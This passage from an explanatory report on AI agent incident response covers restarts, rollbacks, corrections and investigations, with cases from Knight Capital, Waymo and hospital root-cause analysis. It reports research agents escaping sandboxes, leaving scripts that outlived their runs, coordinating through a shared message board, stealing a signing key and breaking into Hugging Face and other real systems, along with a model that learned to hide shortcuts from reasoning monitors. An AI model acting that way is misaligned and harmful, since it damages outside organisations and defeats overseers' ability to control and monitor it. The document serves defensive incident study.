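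The design has two main requirements. The off switch must be outside the program, so that it works even when the program misbehaves. The program must also keep all important data in a separate store, such as a database, so that a crash destroys only temporary information. Candea and Fox divided their prototype into small components and restarted them separately, a technique they called micro-rebooting. Each restart took less than a second. When restarts are this fast, operators can restart a component they only suspect has failed.

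An agent also needs an off switch that doesn't depend on its cooperation. But stopping the model may not stop the programs it has started. Wijk and colleagues found that some of OpenAI's agents left scripts behind to report on the scoring process after their runs had ended. On Hugging Face's servers, agents installed a program that checked for new commands every five seconds, and it would have stayed in place even if OpenAI had stopped every run.

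A restart also doesn't help when the same input reliably causes the same failure, or when the fault is in the saved data, because the program will load the same data again. Candea and Fox excluded data errors from their proposal, along with components that keep running but produce false results. An agent that falsifies its tool records belongs in the second group.

### Overload that outlasts its trigger

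Some failures continue after their trigger is gone. Suppose a website can answer 1,000 requests a second and normally receives 700. If a visitor's app gets no answer within two seconds, it repeats the request, up to three times. A brief network fault creates a long queue, so the site's answers now arrive after the two-second limit. Every request therefore reaches the site four times, for a total of 2,800 a second. The network recovers, but the site remains overloaded because it is using all its capacity on answers that arrive too late to be used.

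Restarting the site empties the queue, but repeated requests can fill it again within seconds. Operators could break the loop by switching off the repeats. They could also admit fewer than 250 new requests a second until the site catches up, since even four copies of each would total less than 1,000 a second.

Engineers call this a metastable failure, and *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (2021) provided a framework for analysing it. *Analyzing metastable failures* (2025), by engineers at Amazon, describes such failures as rare, because automatic safeguards handle the vast majority of faults in cloud services. But a safeguard such as repeating failed requests can also keep the failure going. Brooker (2021) quotes the original paper's argument that the root cause is the loop that sustains the failure, rather than the trigger. Many different triggers can start the same loop, so removing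 it prevents more outages than removing any one trigger.

OpenAI's outage of 4 July also began with too much activity on a server. It was probably not a metastable failure, since the rebuilt server could handle its traffic, but it is still useful to distinguish the trigger from the conditions that sustain a problem. Closing the flaw that gave agents administrator access left the impossible tasks, long runs and shared server in place.

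Automated repair can make such problems worse. In TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026), the engineer Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata warns that an agent can make one wrong decision and then compound it with further actions. He gives the example of an agent that restarts an unhealthy service. If the service is failing because of overload, each restart temporarily reduces capacity further. A repair agent should therefore have a limit on restarts, after which it has to call a person.

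### Knight Capital's rollback

Rolling back can also make an incident worse. On 1 August 2012, the American brokerage Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after a faulty software update. The US Securities and Exchange Commission describes the incident in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013).

Knight used a program called a router to divide customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to stock exchanges. The router still contained an old feature called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg used a counter to detect when an order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program without checking whether Power Peg still worked.

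In July 2012 Knight installed new code on the router's servers, but a technician missed one of the eight. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting attached to each order, that had once switched on Power Peg. When the market opened, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg. Power Peg had no working counter, so it kept sending orders long after it had bought or sold enough shares. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades.

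Knight's engineers tried to find the fault while the router was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. This restored the old code, so flagged orders began to activate Power Peg on those servers too. If the router was spreading orders evenly, the rollback raised the share of flagged orders that went wrong from one-eighth to 100%.

The engineers rolled back the software, but the incoming orders still carried the flag. The old code had been harmless only because earlier orders did not carry it. Power Peg had also been broken for seven years, so the earlier version was not really a "last good version". Before rolling back, a team should check that the earlier version still works with current data and the programs around it.

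Disconnecting the router would have been safer, because it would have stopped the losses whatever their cause. But the SEC found that Knight had no procedures for halting the router when it behaved abnormally or for guiding staff through a serious incident. Knight's eventual loss averaged roughly $10 million for each minute the fault continued. When the SEC announced the case, it also said that Knight had responded too narrowly to earlier problems and had not properly considered their root causes.

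### What needs restoring after an agent incident

An agent incident can affect much more than the program that ran the agent:

| What may need restoring | How to restore it | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Code and settings | Reinstall an earlier version | Data and other programs that no longer fit that version |
| Infrastructure | Rebuild machines from clean copies | Altered files brought back with the copies |
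| Credentials | Revoke and replace them | Anything that someone did or copied with the old ones |
| The agent's memory | Return it to an earlier state | Notes and files the agent left elsewhere |
| Model weights | Load an earlier checkpoint | Other models trained from the later one |
| Training data | Remove the faulty examples | Models that have already learned from them |
| Effects on the outside world | Repair damage, warn those affected, compensate them | Stolen data, lost time and broken trust |

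Developers can reverse changes to code, machines, memory and weights if they have kept a good copy. They can replace a stolen password, but they can't make it secret again. Effects on other people are the hardest to reverse. For example, OpenAI's agents copied private Hugging Face data into public datasets, and deleting those datasets doesn't delete any copies that strangers have made.

An agent's work is easier to undo if the developer has planned for that. Candea and Fox distinguish between requests that a program can safely repeat and those it can't. Repeating "set the price to $20" leaves the price at $20, but repeating "raise the price by $20" raises it again. The developer can make the second request safe by giving it a unique number, so that the shop's database ignores repeats. For requests that remain unsafe to repeat, Candea and Fox list three options: roll the request back, compensate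 for it, or tolerate the inconsistency.

Suppose an agent crashes halfway through arranging a business trip. It can roll back an unsaved change to the company's calendar. It can compensate for a hotel booking by cancelling it, perhaps for a fee. If it has sent a colleague the wrong arrival time, it can only send a correction. A duplicate reminder may be harmless enough to tolerate.

Databases offer a form of undo called a transaction, in which either all of a group of changes take effect or none do. A developer can do something similar by having an agent work on a copy, checking the result, and then applying all the changes at once. This rarely works across several companies' systems, because a hotel and an airline won't lock their records while waiting for each other. The developer can instead pair each step with one that compensates for it, and run the compensating steps in reverse order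 if the task fails. Database engineers call this a saga. Steps that nobody can undo, such as sending an email, should come last and may need a person's approval.

Even when each compensating step is reliable, a longer run is less likely to be fully undone. If each of 20 steps has an independent 99% chance of being undone, the chance of undoing all 20 is 0.99^20, or about 82%. A saga also covers only the actions the developer anticipated. OpenAI's agents did much of their damage through routes outside their official tools, and no compensating step existed for breaking into Hugging Face.

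Time limits provide some protection against unexpected actions. Candea and Fox recommend that programs hold every resource on a lease, which expires unless the program renews it. OpenAI says that on 9 July, agents obtained access tokens from its package server that were valid for a year. Tokens that expired at the end of each run would have left less to clean up.

### The restart of 7 July

OpenAI had the rebuilt package server online less than five and a half hours after its responders opened a security incident on 5 July, and it approved restarting its hacking tests on 7 July. The responders had repaired what they knew about, but many of the conditions behind the earlier trouble were the same as before:

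| Condition | Before the outage | When tests resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Known flaw giving administrator access | Open | Closed |
| Shared login for the package server | In use | Removed from new runs |
| Agents' old messages | On the server | Wiped |
| Server able to reach the internet | Yes | Yes |
| Separate runs sharing the server | Yes | Yes |
| Other flaws in the server | Unknown to OpenAI | Unknown to OpenAI |
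| Tasks that were probably impossible | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI's persistent research model in use | Yes | Yes |

Removing the shared login did not take away the agents' message board. Wijk and colleagues found that on the rebuilt server, agents could leave messages with only the minimal permissions needed to install software. The removal must have looked like an important improvement, because agents had used the login to write their first messages.

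Much of the quiet period after the repair also gave no evidence that the repair worked, because the agents most likely to test it weren't running. An agent reached the internet about 47 hours after the rebuilt server came online, but the hacking tests were off for at least the first 22 of those hours. The earliest runs in the outside investigators' transcripts began at about 21:00 on 7 July, about three hours before the new breach. Other runs may have started earlier that day, since the investigators had transcripts only from agents that had used the message board.

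The three failed attempts to get online through the new server on 6 July were also weak evidence. They could show that a particular route was closed, but could not rule out others. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. If each agent had a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a new route, three attempts would almost certainly miss it, but at least one of 20,000 agents working independently would find it about 86% of the time.

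### What survived the clean-up

Restoring one part of a system can leave another part in place that undoes the repair. Container resets erased agents' recent memory but not their messages on a shared message board, so agents began saving notes there to recover their work after a reset. Long after most of the original runs had ended on 12 July, another group of agents found the board and adopted the first group's method of signing messages. Cleaning up only the agents' own containers would have left this shared memory intact. Before restarting an agent, responders need to find every place where it could have written something that it or another agent will read later.

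Secrets can survive in the same way. On 13 July agents stole the package server's signing key, which the server used to mark credentials as genuine. Anyone with the key could create new administrator credentials. Six days later, agents running on another internal model found the key material in a part of the server's storage that required no login, and they used it to regain administrator access. Responders have to replace the signing key before they delete administrator accounts that agents created, because an intruder who still has a working key can make more.

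A restart can carry out an attack. Agents had altered a trusted program in the package server's store. If OpenAI's test system had then created or restarted a target that used this program, the altered version could have loaded automatically.

Wijk and colleagues describe agents that tried to crash their own targets in experiments, hoping that the system would replace them with easier versions. The investigators doubt that the plan could have worked, because the test system may never have fetched targets from the store the plan relied on. Even so, an engineer who restarted a crashed target would have been doing what the agents wanted. Before restarting anything after a break-in, responders should compute each program's fingerprint, a short code derived from the file's contents, and check it against a trusted one kept on a separate machine.

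### Shutting down the model

OpenAI went much further after 20 July. It began rebuilding the compromised cluster along with its database and storage, and it treated the model as something that might be unsafe to restart:

- By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the family of research models, and OpenAI had locked down the weights.
- On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main research model and of models derived from it.
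- On 29 July it found and shut down another checkpoint from the same family, which had been receiving little traffic.

The last discovery came six days after staff had reported that the family was shut down. OpenAI doesn't describe how it missed the checkpoint. A large developer saves many copies of a model during training, and researchers may use some of them for small experiments. To shut down a model reliably, the developer needs a list of every saved copy that shows where each one is running and which other models came from it.

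That last item is difficult because a developer can train a new model on an older model's outputs. This method, called distillation, can pass on behaviour without copying any weights. Wijk and colleagues did not examine whether the research model had contributed training data to OpenAI's products. OpenAI now plans to test the alignment of models it uses for distillation, even if it never releases them.

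OpenAI also had to decide which models the problem affected. GPT-5.6 Sol had run about 5% of the agents in the attack, but it remained in use, and the outside investigators relied on it in August. OpenAI seems to have allowed this because its products have safeguards that the hacking tests lacked. The internal model whose agents regained administrator access on 19 July came from the same family as OpenAI's next model, Astra, though OpenAI says the two had different post-training, the later stage that shapes much of a model's behaviour. Belonging to the same family is a reason to test a model for the problem, but it doesn't show that the model has it.

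### Choosing a clean checkpoint

Rolling back a model means loading a checkpoint from before the problem began, but the start may be hard to date. A checkpoint from 11 May, the day before OpenAI's agents left their first message, might still be unsafe, because the model that wrote the message must already have been inclined to seek help from other agents. OpenAI also found that probing of the computing environment increased gradually during training, so there may be no single moment when the model became unsafe.

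Developers could instead test the checkpoints themselves in a sealed environment. With 64 checkpoints in order, they could test one near the middle, discard the half that the result rules out, and repeat. This would take about six rounds if every checkpoint saved after the problem began shows the behaviour.

Each round still requires many runs. If a bad checkpoint breaks its limits in one run out of 200, it takes 598 clean runs to reduce the chance of missing the problem to 5%. Over six rounds, the chance of missing a bad checkpoint at least once could be as high as 26%. Keeping the overall risk at 5% would take about 951 clean runs per round. The tests also have to include conditions that could trigger bad behavior, because a checkpoint that behaves well alone on solvable tasks might still join a message board when given an impossible one.

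If a developer retrains an earlier checkpoint with the same faulty rewards, the model may learn the same behaviour again. The checkpoint will also lack useful skills that the model learned later. A developer may therefore prefer to correct the latest model, but then needs evidence that the correction has done more than make the behaviour rarer in familiar tests.

### Conditions for a restart

A company can reduce the pressure to improvise by agreeing on its restart conditions before an incident. The conditions below follow from the failures described above, and the right-hand column shows how they apply to the 7 July decision.

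| Condition | Had OpenAI met it on 7 July? |
|---|---|
| The harmful activity has stopped, and responders have looked for programs, messages and credentials left behind | Partly: it wiped the server's messages and revoked agents' credentials, but the leaders did not know about the message board |
| The team can explain the incident, including what earlier responders found | No |
| The repair removes the conditions that made the incident possible, as well as the flaw that agents used | No: the server was still shared and could still reach the internet |
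| Restored software and data come from copies that the agents could not have altered | Probably, since OpenAI started with a fresh server |
| Testers have tried hard to defeat the repair in a sealed copy | No public evidence beyond three failed requests |
| Someone or something will notice a recurrence quickly and can stop it | No: nothing was monitoring the agents' reasoning |
| The restart begins on a small scale | No: it involved tens of thousands of agents |
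| A named person has approved the restart and recorded the reasons | OpenAI approved it, but has not said who did or why |

Some of the conditions matter more than others. Cutting the server off from the internet would have blocked the agents' new route, and OpenAI might have kept the runs apart if it had known clearly about the message board. But a written approval based on the same information would probably have allowed the same restart.

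Starting with a small number of agents limits the damage but may not reveal the problem. Suppose 3% of agents would join a message board if they had the chance. A trial with 100 agents would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. But agents joined largely because others had already posted something useful, so they might not join in a small trial even if they would in a full test. OpenAI would have needed to increase the number of agents gradually and read what they wrote at each stage.

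A long pause in hacking tests can delay safety work as well as products, because OpenAI uses the tests to decide what safeguards a model needs before release. Other researchers also needed the package server. But OpenAI could have restarted the tests and the server separately, by bringing the server back for ordinary research while keeping the tests off, or by running the tests with the necessary software already installed and no connection to the server.

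The choice can be put as a rough calculation. Let p₀ be the chance of a serious breach if the company restarts now, and p₁ the chance if it first spends d days on further checks. If a breach would cost H and each day of delay costs k, waiting is worthwhile when

(p₀ − p₁)H > kd.

Suppose waiting three more days would cost $1 million a day and reduce the chance of another breach from 20% to 5%. Waiting would be worthwhile if a breach would cost more than $20 million. Nobody could have known the real figures on 7 July, but to make even rough estimates, OpenAI would have had to ask how likely another breach was.

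By the same reasoning, some systems should stop on weaker evidence than others. Candea and Fox's components lost less than a second when someone restarted them unnecessarily, so suspecting a fault was enough reason to restart them. An unnecessary halt at Knight might have cost it some business, but far less than $10 million a minute. Stopping a hospital's medication system may harm patients, so its operators might instead switch to a limited mode in which software can suggest doses but only staff can give them.

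A company may also underestimate H because much of the harm falls on others. A delay in July would have affected mainly OpenAI, whereas the break-in largely harmed Hugging Face and a Modal customer, which had no say in the restart. The person who approves a restart should therefore count harm to outsiders in full, and should not also be responsible for finishing the tests on time.

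## Corrections that outlast the patch

A safe restart gets a system running again, but the conditions behind the incident remain until someone changes them. Most post-mortems end with a list of proposed changes, some of which prevent far more than others. Three questions help to distinguish a surface patch from a correction to a system-level cause:

- Would the change stop a different agent that had the same aim but took another route?
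- Does it act on a cause that several incidents share?
- Can someone test it in a way that would show if it didn't work?

The company that lost its customer database could revoke the agent's delete permission, but that fix does poorly on all three questions. Even a successful test would show only that one command no longer works. A backup that no agent can reach does much better, because it limits the loss whatever destroys the data. The company can test the backup by restoring the data every month, and the same fix would have helped PocketOS. A backup doesn't stop an agent from confusing two databases, so the company should also keep the credentials for live data away from agents that don't need them.

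OpenAI's July rebuild of its package server was a surface patch by this standard, because agents got back online through another flaw within two days.

### Strong and weak actions

Safety engineers rank corrections partly by how much they rely on people to remember and follow instructions. The best corrections remove the hazard by design, the next best put a guard in front of it, and the weakest warn people about it. Hospital researchers often use a more detailed version, the US Department of Veterans Affairs' action hierarchy. The table gives examples of each level, with rough equivalents for AI agents.

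| Strength | In a hospital | For an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Simpler processes, standard equipment, devices that make the error impossible | No network path from the sandbox to the internet |
| Intermediate | Checklists, better software, more staff | A monitor that flags suspicious runs for review |
| Weak | Training, new policies, warnings, double checks | An instruction to stay within limits |

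The Institute for Healthcare Improvement's *Action Hierarchy Tool* gives the example of a patient who went home from hospital without her doctor learning about her chest X-ray result. She returned a year later with advanced lung cancer. A weak response would update the policy on communicating test results. An intermediate one would give every X-ray patient standard information about following up. A strong one would have the hospital's system automatically flag such results in the papers it sends to the doctor and require an acknowledgement.

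### How often hospitals choose weak actions

Hospitals have used root-cause analysis for decades, so researchers can count the solutions it produces. *Our current approach to root cause analysis* (Kellogg, Hettinger and colleagues, 2017) reviewed all 302 analyses that a large US teaching hospital carried out between 2001 and 2008. Only 106 proposed any solutions. Of the 499 solutions, 20% were training and 15% were reminders of an existing policy, while fewer than 5% changed the physical environment. After surgeons left a sponge inside one patient, the investigating team decided that the hospital's counting policy worked as written and proposed re-emphasising it at staff meetings.

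Over the eight years, the hospital investigated 25 cases of objects left inside patients. Kellogg and colleagues suggest that such events kept happening because the solutions were weak. That is plausible, but the study has no comparison hospital that chose stronger solutions. The hospital performed about 35,000 operations a year, so these events affected roughly one in 11,000, and even good corrections might not have eliminated them.

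Kwok, Mah and Pang (2020), in *Our first review*, later graded the 760 recommendations from 214 analyses over two years, covering all of Hong Kong's public hospitals. They rated 82% as weak, 15% as medium and 2% as strong. Although 49% of the causes the investigators listed concerned the system rather than the behaviour of staff or patients, their recommendations often failed to address these causes. In one case, a patient received the wrong dose of an antibiotic partly because a nurse, a dispenser and a pharmacist had communicated unclearly. The investigators recommended discussing the incident at a training forum and a nurses' meeting, which left the way staff communicated unchanged.

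*Exploring the “Black Box” of Recommendation Generation in Local Health Care Incident Investigations* (Lea, Lawton and colleagues, 2023) combined 11 studies, including these two. Fewer than 7% of the recommendations that fitted the hierarchy were strong. None of the studies fully reported whether incidents recurred, and Lea and colleagues note that the hierarchy has little empirical support in health care. The evidence therefore shows that hospitals rarely choose the actions that safety engineers prefer, but not how many incidents those actions would have prevented.

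Hospitals are also less likely to complete the strong actions they choose than the weak ones. *Putting the ‘Action’ in RCA2* (2024) followed 148 corrective actions at one US medical centre, which completed 97.6% of the weak ones (about 82) but only 73.3% of the strong ones (about 11 of 15). AI companies are probably also tempted to favour weak actions, because adding a sentence to an agent's instructions takes minutes, while redesigning a research network takes months.

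### Waymo's school-bus recall

Waymo's driverless taxis show that fixing the fault investigators found does not always prevent the harm. US drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or extending its stop arm, so children can cross the road. In 2025, some Waymo cars stopped for a bus but set off again too soon.

Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a form it filed with the US road safety regulator. Its cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. As a result, some cars that had stopped for a school bus calculated that they were in its way and drove on. Waymo identified the fault in October and had updated all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November. The update prioritized staying stopped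 for a school bus over getting out of its way. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault, but no collisions.

Eight weeks later, on 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, passed a school bus that was picking up children. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, describes a different sequence of events. The car stopped for the bus and asked a remote human assistant whether the bus had active signals. The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out.

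The update may have worked as Waymo described, because the January error came from the remote assistant's answer. But a correction aimed at the harm would have covered every reason a car might set off too soon. Waymo could, for example, require the car's sensors to confirm that the stop arm has retracted before the car acts on an assistant's answer.

On 6 November 2026 the regulator opened a review of whether the fix was adequate. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), most of the incidents the regulator had identified happened after Waymo said the update was complete. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) cautions that the review is not a verdict and that the total number of incidents is not public. Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

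Most of the incidents could have come after the fix even if it greatly reduced their rate, because the period after it was much longer. The update ended 56 days after the first known incident, and the regulator opened its review 354 days after that. If the daily rate had stayed the same, about 86% of the incidents would have come after the fix. If only 51% did, which is still most of them, the rate fell by about 84%. School holidays and changes in how much the cars drove would alter these figures, but without the incident counts, outsiders can't tell whether the fix removed most of the problem or hardly any of it.

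### Grading OpenAI's plan

OpenAI's August report includes a plan to prevent another incident like the Hugging Face attack. Applying the hospital hierarchy to its main items gives roughly these grades:

| Item | What OpenAI plans | Grade | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Virtual-machine sandboxes and two separate layers of network controls for high-risk code | Strong | Some runs can still use a web service |
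| Shared services | Package server removed, and remaining services isolated, restricted or replaced | Strong | Agents could leave messages on any service they share |
| Monitoring | Wider monitoring of reasoning, machines and networks | Intermediate | Someone or something still has to respond |
| Training | Rewards that discourage misaligned behaviour, and more safety training | Promising but unproven | The model may learn to hide the behaviour |
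| Escalation rules | A list of behaviours that staff must report, with a response for each level of severity | Weak on its own | Staff have to recognise the behaviour and follow the rule |
| Decision rights | Clearer authority to pause work and approve restoration | Weak on its own | The plan names no specific roles |

**Isolation.** OpenAI says technical controls now bar high-risk runs from any direct or indirect connection to the internet, except through a service that provides stored copies of web pages. Other research runs may use this service to fetch live pages with OpenAI's case-by-case approval. Isolation guards well against other routes, because a network barrier can block an agent whichever software flaw it finds. But the web service needs particularly careful testing, because agents misused OpenAI's earlier web service in May even though it also had central controls.

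Taking the package server out of the agents' environment removes a hazard completely, which is the strongest kind of correction. But OpenAI also found cases in training where agents wrote notes on other shared systems, often as reminders to themselves. Other agents found the notes, realized they were not the only agents there, and began to cooperate. Removing one server doesn't prevent this. Giving each run storage that no other run can read would address the shared cause.

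**Monitoring.** Besides monitoring agents' reasoning, OpenAI is adding tripwires, decoys that set off an alarm when an agent touches them. They should produce few false alarms because a legitimate run doesn't need to use a decoy. Automated programs will also regularly test whether the controls still work. These measures can shorten an incident but don't remove the conditions that start one.

Hospitals rank training low among corrections because staff forget what they learned, get tired and leave. These reasons don't apply to a model in the same way, because retraining changes every copy and the change lasts. Retraining may also address a cause that many incidents share, since OpenAI found that it had rewarded some of the behaviour in training. But it is hard to know what the model has learned. A model that stops probing its sandbox in tests may have learned to respect limits in general, or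 only to recognise that kind of test.

OpenAI also plans to set thresholds for intervening during training, but it has not published them. Staff would contain misbehaviour at once, correct it during the same training run, or correct it before the next one, depending on how serious it is. This could be one of the most useful changes, because OpenAI discovered the rise in probing only when it reviewed old training runs after the attack.

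Escalation rules and decision rights would count as weak actions in a hospital because they depend on people following a policy. But they address one of the best-documented causes of the attack, the failure to act on early warnings or pass them on. Lea and colleagues cite researchers who argue for judging a recommendation by how well it fits the risk, which seems fairer here than judging it by type alone. OpenAI could also strengthen the rules by having software automatically pause a test when separate runs exchange messages.

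The plan does not include finding and removing impossible tasks, although such tasks seem to have contributed to the attack. OpenAI could have experts check the tasks that no model has solved, and give agents credit for correctly reporting that a task is impossible.

Much of the plan was also unfinished in August. Several lists headed "Changes made" describe controls that OpenAI "is developing" or rules that "will" exist, so the headings overstate what the company had done.

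In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) approves of some of the practical steps but thinks OpenAI wrongly treats the problem as mostly prosaic. OpenAI's plan is indeed more specific about networks than about why its models tried to leave them. Still, better isolation is a sensible priority while the causes in training remain uncertain, because it can work regardless of why a model tries to get out. It would do little to stop an agent from misusing access it legitimately has.

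### The hundredfold reduction

After the incident, OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model breaks into infrastructure outside its task. The most impressive figure OpenAI reports is that this rate "can drop over 100x" with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses. The rate also drops with the Codex setup.

The size of the reduction is uncertain because OpenAI gives neither the original rate nor the number of runs. Suppose agents broke out in 100 of 1,000 runs with the research setup and in one of 1,000 with the ChatGPT setup. That is a hundredfold reduction, but the second rate is based on a single event. Even if the first rate were exactly right, the 95% confidence interval would include a reduction of only about 18-fold. The wording "can drop" also leaves it unclear whether the reported reduction occurred in every version of the test.

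OpenAI tested a hacking scenario it already knew, and the result may not apply to ordinary training tasks, which the first message board grew out of. OpenAI also changed the instructions and the software together, so the comparison doesn't show which of them helped.

The number of agents also matters. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and a hundredfold reduction would leave about seven. Seven agents would find less and share less, so the damage might fall by much more than a factor of 100. But only one agent was needed to find the Hugging Face credentials and post them for the rest.

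### When a correction hides the symptom

Some corrections make a problem harder to see without solving it. Google gave an example in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* in October 2026. The company had meant to penalise a model for taking shortcuts during training, but accidentally applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning too. Shortcuts the model openly discussed fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

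After the penalty, a monitor that relied on the model to mention its shortcuts would have missed more than one in three, up from about one in nine. Someone who only searched the reasoning for shortcuts would still have reported a great success, because the penalty had made the reasoning less reliable as evidence of whether the penalty worked. Google cites the episode as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

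The result comes from one accidental training run, so the same mistake might have a larger or smaller effect on another model. It is still a warning for OpenAI, which plans to monitor its models' reasoning and to use more reward models (programs that score behaviour in training) to discourage misalignment. If those reward models read the reasoning, which OpenAI's plan doesn't specify, the training could gradually make the monitoring less reliable.

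Developers can check for this by measuring shortcuts without relying on the model's account. They could leave a copy of the answers in the test environment and record every time an agent opens it. If agents mention the file less often but open it just as often, the correction has only hidden the behaviour.

### The case for a quick patch

Patches are still worth making, because a known flaw is dangerous until it is closed, and a company can often close it long before it understands the deeper causes. In its *guidelines for development of strong corrective actions*, the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, accepts weaker actions as temporary measures until stronger ones are ready, and recommends at least one strong or intermediate action for each root cause.

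Waymo's update was a useful patch. The company decided on it on 30 October, outside its normal release schedule, and had installed it on every affected car 18 days later. As of its December recall report, Waymo had linked no citation after 14 November to the original fault. Waiting for a complete review of how the cars behave around school buses would have left a known fault on the road longer. OpenAI's July patch also had a benefit beyond its own network, because the company reported the flaw to JFrog, whose other customers might have had it too.

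A patch can relieve the pressure to do anything else. Once the alerts stop and managers move on, the harder correction may never be finished, as happened with a quarter of the strong actions at the US medical centre. A company can reduce this risk by recording each patch as temporary, with an expiry date and the name of the person responsible for its replacement. If the replacement isn't ready by then, someone senior should have to approve an extension and explain the delay.

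### Checking that a correction works

A team that designs a correction around one incident will naturally test it on that incident. A second team should therefore write variants of the incident and keep them secret from the first team until the correction is finished. Variants of the Hugging Face attack might involve a different shared service, an office task instead of a hacking task, or an agent that discovers another agent's notes by accident.

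Variety matters more than repetition when testing a correction. Suppose agents could take ten routes out of a sandbox, and a correction closes eight of them, including the one used in the incident. Testing that route a thousand times will never reveal the two that remain open. If testers try five of the ten routes at random, they have a 22% chance of missing both open ones. If they try eight, the chance falls to about 2%.

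Real testers don't have a complete list of routes, so they also need adversarial tests, in which people or AI agents are given a goal and try to defeat the correction any way they can. OpenAI intends to use its own models for this and to run such tests continuously. If a system has several barriers, the testers should also switch off each barrier in turn in a sealed copy of the system and attack the rest. Otherwise, a strong outer barrier may hide that the inner one doesn't work.

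After the correction goes into use, the company has to track whether similar incidents return. It should define "similar" by the harm rather than by what caused it. Waymo's January incident clearly counts as a recurrence if the category is "car passes a stopped school bus", but not if it is "car thinks it is blocking the bus". The company also needs to record the number of runs or journeys so that it can calculate a rate. A fall in reports isn't enough to show that incidents have fallen, because people may be reporting less. Lea and colleagues point to research showing that hospital reporting systems detect only a minority of incidents.

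It takes a long time to tell whether a correction has made a rare failure less frequent. The hospital that Kellogg and colleagues studied had about three cases a year of objects left inside patients. Even if a correction did nothing, the hospital would have about a 21% chance of going six months without a case and a 4% chance of going a full year. For AI agents, the number of runs matters more than the time. Anthropic found incidents in about one run in 23,500, so it would need roughly 70,000 similar runs without an incident to be reasonably confident that the rate had fallen at all.

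Someone also has to set a date to review the results. ASHRM's *After Your Root Cause Analysis Tip Sheet* (2025), from a US association of health-care risk managers, recommends a follow-up meeting within 60 days of the final meeting of the analysis. At that meeting, the team looks at the data, designs new actions if the first ones aren't working, and escalates anything that staff haven't finished. For 12 to 18 months, it then checks that staff keep to the changes.

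AI developers may replace a model well before 18 months are up, so they can't rely on a fixed schedule alone. A correction that contained one model may not contain a more capable successor, so developers should repeat the tests before any new model runs in the same environment and whenever agents get new tools. OpenAI's plan includes regular security tests and alignment checks throughout a model's life, but it gives no completion dates for its unfinished items, so outsiders can't tell when one is overdue.

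## Who investigates, with what access and what duty to report

Outsiders can't easily judge OpenAI's plan because OpenAI holds almost all the records that could show whether it works. Most AI incidents are hard to investigate from outside for the same reason. The investigator can be the developer, outsiders it invites, or a public body with legal powers.

| | Developer | Invited outsiders | Public body |
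|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the scope | The developer | Both sides, but the developer can refuse a question | The public body, within its legal mandate |
| Who holds the evidence | The developer | The developer, which decides what to share | The public body can take custody of evidence or demand it |
| Who can publish | The developer | The outsiders, often after the developer has redacted their report | The public body |
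| Example | Anthropic's review of its hacking tests | METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI | The NTSB after an air crash |

These arrangements can overlap. OpenAI, for example, wrote its own report on the Hugging Face attack and drew partly on the outside investigation.

### When the developer investigates itself

A developer can start investigating at once and knows its own systems. But it has commercial reasons to prefer a mild explanation, and nobody else has the records needed to correct its mistakes.

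Anthropic has already had to revise its account of how its models broke into real systems during hacking tests. Its first review, published on 30 July, covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August, while gathering transcripts for an outside investigation that METR had not yet begun, Anthropic discovered a set that its own search had missed. That set included a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January 2026. The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those without finding anything else as serious. The count now stands at four incidents in seven runs.

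Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude had written in its chain of thought that the systems it attacked were part of a simulation. The company now says it should not have drawn such strong conclusions about Claude's beliefs from Claude's own statements. It blames recklessness and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way justifies continuing.

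In the case that worries Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Anthropic reran the model from several points in the transcript, adding clearer signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged a greater risk of real harm but still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also looked for a cause in training but could not identify a single one.

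The revision shows that a company can correct itself even when doing so does some harm to its reputation. But the public had only the milder version for weeks, and no outsider had the transcripts needed to challenge it.

A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that no independent institution would have discovered the OpenAI or Anthropic incidents if the companies had kept quiet. This seems right for the Anthropic incidents. When Anthropic published its first account, it had reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed the activity. The argument fits the Hugging Face attack less well, because Hugging Face had detected and disclosed the intrusion before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible.

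Governments can have the same conflict of interest. The UK's AI Security Institute tests advanced models for the government, and its *Incident Report* describes what went wrong in one of its own hacking tests in July 2026. The institute ran a challenge 122 times with several models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Nine of those runs were among the 43 that used Claude Mythos 5, and the other was among the 35 that used GPT-5.6 Sol. The models can't be cleanly compared on these rates, because some agents found and reused accounts that earlier ones had left behind.

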